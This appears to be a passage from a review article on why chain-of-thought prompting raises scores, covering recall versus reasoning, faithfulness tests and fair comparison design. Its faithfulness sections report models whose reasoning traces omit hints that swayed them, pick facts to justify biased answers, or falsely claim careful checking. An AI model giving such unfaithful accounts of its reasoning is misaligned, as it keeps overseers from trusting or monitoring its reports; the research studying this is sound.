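A model may score higher after writing out steps for several reasons: it reasoned better, the extra tokens gave the network more computation, writing the steps brought up a useful fact, the new prompt made its answers easier to grade, or it attempted more questions. For single-fact questions, the evidence points mostly to better recall. The case that the steps themselves help is stronger for arithmetic and for questions that link several facts.

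### Do questions that need reasoning gain more?

If thinking helps by breaking a question into steps, questions with several steps should gain the most. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA Verified, which labels questions that require reasoning and questions that have multiple steps. They called a question complex if it had either label and simple otherwise, then compared Ω, their measure of the relative gain in pass@k, between the two groups.

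The results gave no evidence that complex questions gained more from thinking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on complex questions included zero, so thinking may not have helped with them at all.

This is only weak evidence that complexity makes no difference. About 90% of the questions (903 of 1,000) have a single step, so the complex group is small and its confidence intervals are wide enough that they could overlap with those for simple questions even if the true gains differed. Ω also divides each gain by the score without thinking, so the same gain counts for less in a group that starts higher. If one group rises from 20% to 25% and another from 40% to 45%, the relative gains are 25% and 12.5%. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need a simple and a complex version of the same question.

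The gains on EntityQuestions are more convincing evidence because all of its questions have a single step, so breaking a question into steps can't explain those gains. It may still contribute elsewhere.

### Where prompted chain of thought helps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Across 1,218 comparisons, chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

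They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On the MMLU exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response. This is a crude way to identify maths, because it counts a question even if the only equation is in the model's response, but the finding fits the other results.

To find out why chain of thought improved results in maths and logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. A model first wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program. It then either answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to software to run. On many datasets, having a plan explained little of the gain. Working through the plan helped more, and using the software usually worked best. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly with carrying out calculations and keeping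 track of the results, neither of which is needed to recall a fact such as who wrote a book.

Sprague and colleagues did not count the 0.7-point gain on other tasks as a success, because chain of thought also uses more computation than direct answering. They suggest giving direct answering the same amount, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

Their conclusion is about prompting and doesn't extend to models trained to reason, some of which recall single facts better with thinking on. But reasoning models don't do better on every task. *To Think or Not To Think* (2026) compared them with ordinary models from the same series on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on one benchmark, ToMBench, but did worse in every pairing on another, ToMATO.

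### Worked examples with invalid steps

If exemplars teach a model how to reason, exemplars with bad reasoning should make its performance much worse. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from those behind CARE and MARGO, tested this with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. One exemplar asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer.

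They tested the model on GSM8K maths problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require linking facts:

| Exemplars | GSM8K, accuracy | Bamboogle, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 39.4 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1% | 33.8 |
| Steps irrelevant to the question | 11.0% | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues write that invalid reasoning steps preserve over 80% to 90% of performance, but that figure includes the performance the model could reach without any steps. Invalid steps preserved about 73% of the gain over step-free exemplars on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle.

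Relevance mattered much more than validity. When the exemplars were irrelevant, the model often wrote irrelevant steps too. This may also explain why accuracy fell from 91.7% to 43.8% in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) when the steps were shuffled among exemplars, so that each question came with steps for a different one.

These results suggest that the model could already solve such problems and the exemplars prompted it to write out a solution. This interpretation also fits the finding that irrelevant sports and coin-flip exemplars helped base models with maths. The results don't show that a model can reason badly and still get the right answer, because the invalid steps were in the exemplars, and when the model answered correctly, its own steps were nearly always valid. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) found that invalid exemplars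 barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Using more invalid exemplars could still harm performance, as Yang and colleagues found with 40.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A basic check is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting traces short or adding a mistake. In one problem, 30% of a group own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

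They repeated these tests on eight multiple-choice tasks, six of which appear below. The middle columns show roughly how often editing the trace changed the answer, averaged over the positions of the edits.

| Task | Answer changed after cutting | Answer changed after a mistake | Accuracy gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA, logic | 26% | 31% | 1.0 points |
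| MMLU, exam questions | 12% | 21% | 3.8 points |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 12% | 23% | −4.7 points |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 11% | 20% | 4.4 points |
| ARC Easy, school science | 2% | 7% | 0.8 points |

The gain in accuracy from chain of thought was a poor indicator of how much answers depended on the written reasoning. When that reasoning was cut short, LogiQA answers changed more than twice as often as TruthfulQA answers, but chain of thought improved accuracy less on LogiQA. Accuracy can stay almost the same if the reasoning corrects some answers and makes about as many others wrong.

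An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the answer, because the first sentence may already contain everything the model needs. The traces averaged only four sentences. Lanham and colleagues also reworded them, which made little difference to accuracy and is evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from information hidden in the phrasing.

Another approach, used in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), is to alter the weights by training models to forget the content of individual steps. Forgetting certain steps made the model argue for a different answer, which suggests that it had been using them. But people didn't find the most influential steps plausible as explanations.

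### Does the trace mention what influenced the answer?

A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something important. To test for this, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a note that an expert chose option B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) used over 9,000 test cases and 11 models, and also reports that models systematically fail to mention hints.

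*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a very different figure for 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced the answers of 12 open models. The models acknowledged the hint only in their thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. They acknowledged it in both in the remaining 32.3%, so their thinking mentioned the hint in nearly 88% of cases. The studies used different models and may have counted mentions differently, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are more faithful.

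Hint tests also check only for an influence that the researchers planted. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes what these tests measure from faithfulness in general. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful traces without adding hints. Models were asked 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

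They gave each question 10 times and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points on that type of comparison.
- The question it got wrong more often was one where the correct answer went against that tendency.

For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places so far apart. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

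GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% without thinking to 0.04% with a small thinking budget. Some of that fall may reflect abstention, because with the small budget Claude failed to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27.1% of questions. With a much larger budget, this happened on only 6.5% of questions, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly.

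Unstable recall may partly explain these pairs, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. A model might recall a different release date for the same film when the question is reworded. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved facts that changed while the argument stayed the same. The researchers argue that the model selects facts to support its answer, because the facts are right for one question and wrong for its reverse. But they only count pairs where the model does much better on one question than on the other, so that pattern would appear even if the model were not selecting facts.

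About 18% of the pairs used the same facts with different arguments, which is the best evidence against a pure recall explanation. The researchers could also partly predict a model's bias from its hidden states before it started reasoning.

They also found bad reasoning behind correct answers to university maths competition problems. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried a single example, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and gave the right answer. An accuracy test would mark that answer correct. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same three developers.

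*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes reasoning traces that contain no false reason but leave out an important part of the decision. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

### Models that learn from the wrong traces

It is often hard to tell whether a reasoning step written in natural language is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models to solve mazes. The training data included traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, that listed every square the algorithm considered. Software could then check whether each step in a model's own trace was valid.

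The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the correct solution but a trace from a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path:

| Training mazes | Trace before the solution | Similar mazes | New cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | from another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
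| Loops allowed | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Loops allowed | from another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training with traces helped a lot, even when the traces were swapped between mazes. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were solving. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between accuracy and validity. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

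Valid traces were common in some models. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops gave a valid trace with 97.7% of its correct solutions. The check is also strict, since one illegal step makes the whole trace invalid.

These models had about 380 million weights and were trained only on mazes, although the researchers report similar results after training Qwen3-8B on the task. The experiment shows that a trace can improve accuracy without describing the problem. But content can still matter. Gekhman and colleagues found that real facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more than meaningless text of the same length. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more broadly against treating these tokens as a record of thinking.

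### What a fixed number of layers can't do

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that written steps help with some problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Theorists compare it to a circuit of simple logic gates whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. Azmary and colleagues mention two classes of these circuits:

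- **AC⁰** circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. They can't determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which is essentially the Coin Flip task.
- **TC⁰** circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, so they can solve Coin Flip.

In both classes, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute when it answers immediately.

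Some problems, such as tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps, appear to need more depth as they get longer. Complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ circuits can't do this tracking for every length. Chain of thought removes the limit by letting the model write down the new order after each swap and feed it back in at the first layer. A 40-layer model that writes 100 steps can perform up to 4,000 layers of computation in sequence.

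The argument is about problems of increasing length. A large enough network could handle problems of any fixed length, so the argument doesn't show that a particular model will fail on a particular short question.

Azmary and colleagues use this argument to help explain why chain of thought improved answers from memory in BanglaCQA. But recalling the number of players in a basketball team mostly requires matching the question to a stored fact, which a shallow circuit can do by comparing the question with every stored entry at once. They also point to long passages and Bangla's complex word forms, but neither makes recall a long sequence of dependent steps.

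The filler experiments also count against this explanation for single-fact questions. Filler recovered most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-try gain without feeding new results back into the network, so most of that gain doesn't seem to require extra sequential depth.

### The case for calling it reasoning

Extra depth more plausibly explains the gains on questions that require linking facts. To name the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a king of Gorkha, a model can first recall his son, Krishna Shah, and then Krishna's son, Rudra Shah. If it identifies Krishna only in the later layers, it may have too few layers left to find Rudra. Writing down Krishna's name lets it start the second lookup from the first layer.

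This may be why exemplars with steps raised text-davinci-002's F1 score on Bamboogle from 20.6 to 45.2. But Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from steps on MuSiQue, another set of linked questions, although 10 of their 14 models improved consistently on StrategyQA, where breaking questions into steps also helps.

Even a gain on linked questions could come from recall, since writing Krishna's name might make facts about his family easier to retrieve. Asking for each fact separately first would help test this. If a model answers both questions correctly but can combine the facts only when it writes out steps, that is good evidence that the steps do more than help it recall individual facts.

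Some researchers think a trace can be a form of reasoning even if it isn't a reliable explanation. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating step-by-step thought counts as reasoning because it can produce new information. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a trace's tokens as storing a computation's state from one step to the next, which they can do even if their ordinary English meaning is misleading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if they leave some things out.

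For someone who only wants the right date, better recall is as useful as better reasoning. The difference matters when predicting which other tasks the prompt will improve. Better recall helps only if the model's weights contain the fact, and it gives no reason to expect better performance on unfamiliar problems.

### What a fair test needs to control

A fair comparison should keep these four things the same with and without steps:

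| Control | Other possible cause of a gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | one model had more training | OpenAI lists the fast and thinking versions of GPT-5 as separate models |
| Wording | the prompt added other instructions | BanglaCQA's chain-of-thought prompt also warned about errors in the passage |
| Token budget | one version had more computation or room to finish | HalluWorld allowed about 16,000 more tokens with thinking |
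| Answer rate | the model attempted more questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained much less on SimpleQA with thinking |

Ideally, both modes would also have had equal training in recalling facts.

Chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering should both have enough tokens to finish, and they should use a similar amount of computation. If a reasoning trace and its answer take 510 tokens and a direct answer takes 10, the model could give 51 direct answers for about the same number of output tokens. A vote over those answers would be a tougher comparison than a single direct answer.

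To control the answer rate, researchers can require an answer to every question with both versions of the prompt, or compare accuracy at the same rate of abstention. Even at the same rate, the model may attempt different questions, so researchers should also compare results question by question.

The test should also include a filler condition with the same length and mode as the real trace. If the model does better with the real trace, the trace's content probably matters. But the useful content might be a related fact rather than a reasoning step. Testing a list of the trace's facts, without the steps that connect them, would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could then change one step and check whether the answer changes as the new step implies.
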